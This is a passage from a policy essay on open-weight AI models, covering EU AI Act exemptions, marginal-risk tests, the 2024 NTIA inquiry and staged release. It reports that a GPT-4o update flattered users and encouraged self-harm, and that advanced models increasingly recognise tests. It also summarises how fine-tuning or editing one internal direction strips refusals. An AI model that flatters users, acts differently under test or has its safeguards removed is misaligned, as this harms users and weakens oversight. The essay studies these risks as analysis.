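| Let researchers run limited tests in real-world conditions | Exempts models made only for scientific research, but excludes real-world testing from its wider exemption for development work |
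| Put basic duties on all foundation models and heavier ones on some | Puts heavier duties on models with "systemic risk" |
| Build public supercomputers (LAION's letter only) | Builds none, though the EU began funding "AI factories" around public supercomputers separately in 2024 |

LAION had also called the term "general purpose AI" too vague. The lawmakers kept it and made it central to the rules for models.

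A company that offers a general-purpose model must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Open-source developers are exempt if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. BLOOM's licence allows all of this but forbids thirteen kinds of use, so it is debatable whether BLOOM qualifies.

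This exemption was in one respect more generous than the position of the joint paper, which had accepted technical documentation as a basic duty for any foundation model on the market. It also removed the problem with energy records, because they are part of that documentation. The Act requires a quality management system only for high-risk AI systems, not for general-purpose models.

Open-source developers still need a policy for respecting copyright, and must publish a summary of what they trained the model on. The summary is easy for EleutherAI, which publishes its datasets, but harder for a company that releases weights without disclosing its data. The law therefore requires from companies a weaker form of the disclosure the collectives had made voluntarily. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* says that most of the duties involve documentation and existing copyright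 and privacy rules, and that many open-source developers already follow such practices.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the exemption does not cover open models with systemic risk, whose developers must meet all their obligations under the Act. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest Pythia model needed about 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or 2.2 × 10²² operations, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, exceeded the threshold.

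Developers above the threshold must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The last two duties fit open weights badly, because a developer may never hear about an incident on someone else's computer, and there is no need to steal a file that is free to download. But the groups can't really object to the principle, because their own paper had proposed a threshold that the AI Office could revise.

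### The marginal-risk test

Lawmakers who want to treat open models differently have to know how much danger openness adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed assessing this as marginal risk, the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. Two of the paper's 25 authors, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, worked at EleutherAI.

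Suppose an open model explains how to write a convincing phishing email. If a search engine or a closed chatbot would help just as much, the marginal risk is close to zero, even though phishing does a lot of harm. If the closed chatbot would refuse and its owner would ban the customer, the marginal risk is higher.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the test in six steps. The assessment that Thinking Machines Lab published of its open-weight model Inkling doesn't follow them formally, but it contains most of what they require:

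| Step | Applied to Inkling |
|---|---|
| Describe the threat | Someone removes the model's refusals and uses it to help make a weapon or attack computers |
| Estimate the risk without open models | Not assessed. The company instead compared Inkling with open models that were already available, some at least as capable in these fields |
| Look at existing defences | Defenders already face models that are at least as strong |
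| Look for added risk | Versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks |
| Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk | Barely discussed, since the company found almost none |
| State the uncertainties | Safety tests are an imperfect guide to what people can do with a model |

The company also ran tests in 17 languages and gave four outside organisations early access. None found that Inkling would meaningfully add to the danger already posed by existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add "material risk".

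This is a fairly thorough assessment, and fine-tuning the model to misbehave was the right test, because strangers can do the same. But Thinking Machines chose an easier comparison than Kapoor and colleagues, who asked what open models add to closed ones and older technology. The company asked what Inkling added to the open models already in circulation.

If every developer makes that comparison, each can truthfully report that its model adds very little risk. Suppose a release is acceptable if it raises the risk by no more than 5%. Ten successive releases that each raise it by 5% would all pass, but together they would raise it by 63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up in this way.

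The answer can also change after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections, and proposes specifying in advance which changes should trigger a new assessment. It also notes that advanced models are getting better at recognising tests, so a reassuring result may be less reliable than it used to be.

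For some harms, the test clearly counts against openness. Biderman has conceded that closed models are clearly safer when it comes to generating CSAM. The owner of a closed image generator can block requests and report users, while someone with the weights can fine-tune the model in private. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making such material.

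### The US inquiry of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments the following February and received 332. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises many of them, but the Initiative campaigns for open source and favoured submissions it agreed with.

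Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, urged the agency to consider marginal risk. EleutherAI argued that restrictions would have large drawbacks and comparatively small benefits. It said that hospitals and government offices could run open models without sending private information to a company. It also said that people familiar with a particular use could examine a model, and its training data if published, for signs that the model was unsafe.

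The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took the other side. Its employee Buck Shlegeris had once talked Connor Leahy out of releasing his copy of GPT-2. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) accepted that existing systems probably weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. MIRI was worried about later ones, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, or rule out unexpected abilities afterwards.

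The agency published its conclusions that July in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024):

| Who | What they wanted | What NTIA recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Judge open models by their marginal risk | Did so |
| EleutherAI | No restrictions on weights | None for now, but keep the option |
| Meta | Common standards for testing and assessing risk | Standard tests, and compulsory audits if appropriate |
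| MIRI | Take account of dangerous future models and releases that nobody can undo | Watch for warning signs and be ready to restrict future models |

NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out. EleutherAI got the immediate result it wanted, but it did not convince NTIA of its case against restrictions.

NTIA made the marginal-risk test stricter. A risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater for large models than for smaller ones or other technology. Restricting a future model's weights was justified only if the model also added to the danger from those already public. The agency warned that it was still unwise to publish an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones existed.

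The president's order limited the inquiry to models with at least tens of billions of parameters. But NTIA acknowledged that people were using much smaller models to make CSAM and nonconsensual sexual images of adults. Restricting the large models would not have addressed the misuse for which the evidence was strongest.

NTIA also saw that proof of danger might arrive only after a developer had published the weights. It proposed watching closed models for early warnings and measuring what it called the "policymaking runway", the time before open models catch up. Its report, *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, quotes estimates of six months to a year and a half. EleutherAI told NTIA that the gap was hard to predict because open models depended on funding that "can disappear at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals".

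By December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind closed models. That left little time to test a closed model, agree that it was dangerous and write a rule before someone published an equivalent. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models.

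### Collectives and companies on the same side

The lawmakers did much of what the collectives asked, but far more powerful organisations made similar requests, so EleutherAI, a small non-profit, probably wasn't decisive. The Open Source Initiative's list includes supportive comments from Meta, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta argued that making American open models widely available was in the national interest.

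In Europe the two sides are hard to separate. GitHub, which signed the joint paper with EleutherAI and LAION, belongs to Microsoft. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might regulate open-source projects as if they were commercial products. In September 2023, LAION's *TOWARDS A TRANSPARENT AI FUTURE* asked the EU to regulate what people do with AI instead of the underlying models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the letter's supporters. The letter also suggested that companies could publish a basic model and keep their fine-tuned versions private, which would suit many of them.

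Some governments also had their own reasons to oppose binding rules on foundation models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. The French company Mistral, which was releasing open weights, lobbied for lighter rules. Unlike the collectives, national governments had votes in the final negotiations.

The Act's tiers resemble the joint paper's proposal, but stricter rules for more powerful models are an obvious compromise that others also thought of. The collectives made a clearer contribution through evidence. They could show lawmakers models built by people who weren't selling anything, and explain exactly which duties a group without lawyers could not meet. A company asking for the same exemption would have looked more self-interested. EleutherAI's staff also helped write the paper on marginal risk, although researchers at Princeton and Stanford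 led it.

### Highly capable models

The collectives mostly defended models that were well behind the best. A model that could do serious damage is harder to defend.

Stephen Casper, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues describe the difficulties in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They value open models for research, and Casper and O'Brien had worked with EleutherAI on filtering dangerous biology out of training data. As an example, they cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because people would have kept their copies.

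Casper and colleagues add that nobody can centrally monitor how people use an open model, and that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, so developers can only make safeguards harder to remove.

These problems make each other worse, because a developer that can't see how people use its model is less likely to discover a mistake that it can't correct.

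Kapoor and colleagues make the best case for open weights. The owner of a closed model alone decides what it may output, so a few owners could set the limits for schools, newspapers and governments. Open weights let other people choose different limits. If everyone relies on the same closed model, they may also all suffer from the same flaw. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a huge number of computers because so many used similar processors.

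Outside researchers can also test claims that a company would prefer not to test, and repeat an experiment years later even if the company has retired the model. Some experiments, such as simulations of how people insult each other online, need a model without safety filters.

Open models also help with defence. Thinking Machines credits them with the discovery that refusals are shallow. Researchers found that they could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal numbers, and that safety training mostly affected the first few words of an answer. They needed the weights to discover these weaknesses, which developers must understand to build better safeguards.

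The case against release is stronger for a model much more dangerous than anything people can already download. A developer can't take weights back after publishing them, so waiting keeps both options open. Selected researchers can do much of the defensive work in the meantime. The argument about power is harder to answer, because the developer would still choose the researchers. EleutherAI itself wrote in 2023 that not every organisation had to be as open as it was.

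### Staged release returns

The dispute became more urgent in 2026. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. An open model with the same abilities could help defenders repair their software, but attackers would get it at the same time.

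Mozilla reported in September that Washington had recently debated a ban and decided against it. Rejecting a ban does not settle how a developer should release a dangerous model, and Thinking Machines has proposed an updated form of the staged release that OpenAI tried with GPT-2. Instead of publishing larger and larger versions, the company would keep the same model and gradually widen access to it:

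1. A small group uses the model through an interface, so that defenders can find and repair weaknesses first.
2. Approved defenders fine-tune it on the company's computers, and approved safety researchers examine its internal workings.
3. The public uses it through an interface while the company watches for misuse.
4. The company publishes the weights if the evidence supports it.

The steps can overlap, and the company does not promise to reach the last one. It would choose the most open option the evidence supported at each point, and might publish a model later if defences improved.

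This is a better plan than OpenAI's, because watching how people use the actual model is more informative than watching them use a smaller one. The plan also suits Thinking Machines commercially, since the company offers hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker. The company plans to publish more detailed criteria, but it has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next step or how anyone would measure whether society was ready.

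Another developer could also undermine the plan by publishing an equivalent model first, as happened with the staged release of GPT-2. The developers most likely to do that now are companies, several of them Chinese, and American or European rules can't easily stop them from publishing model weights.
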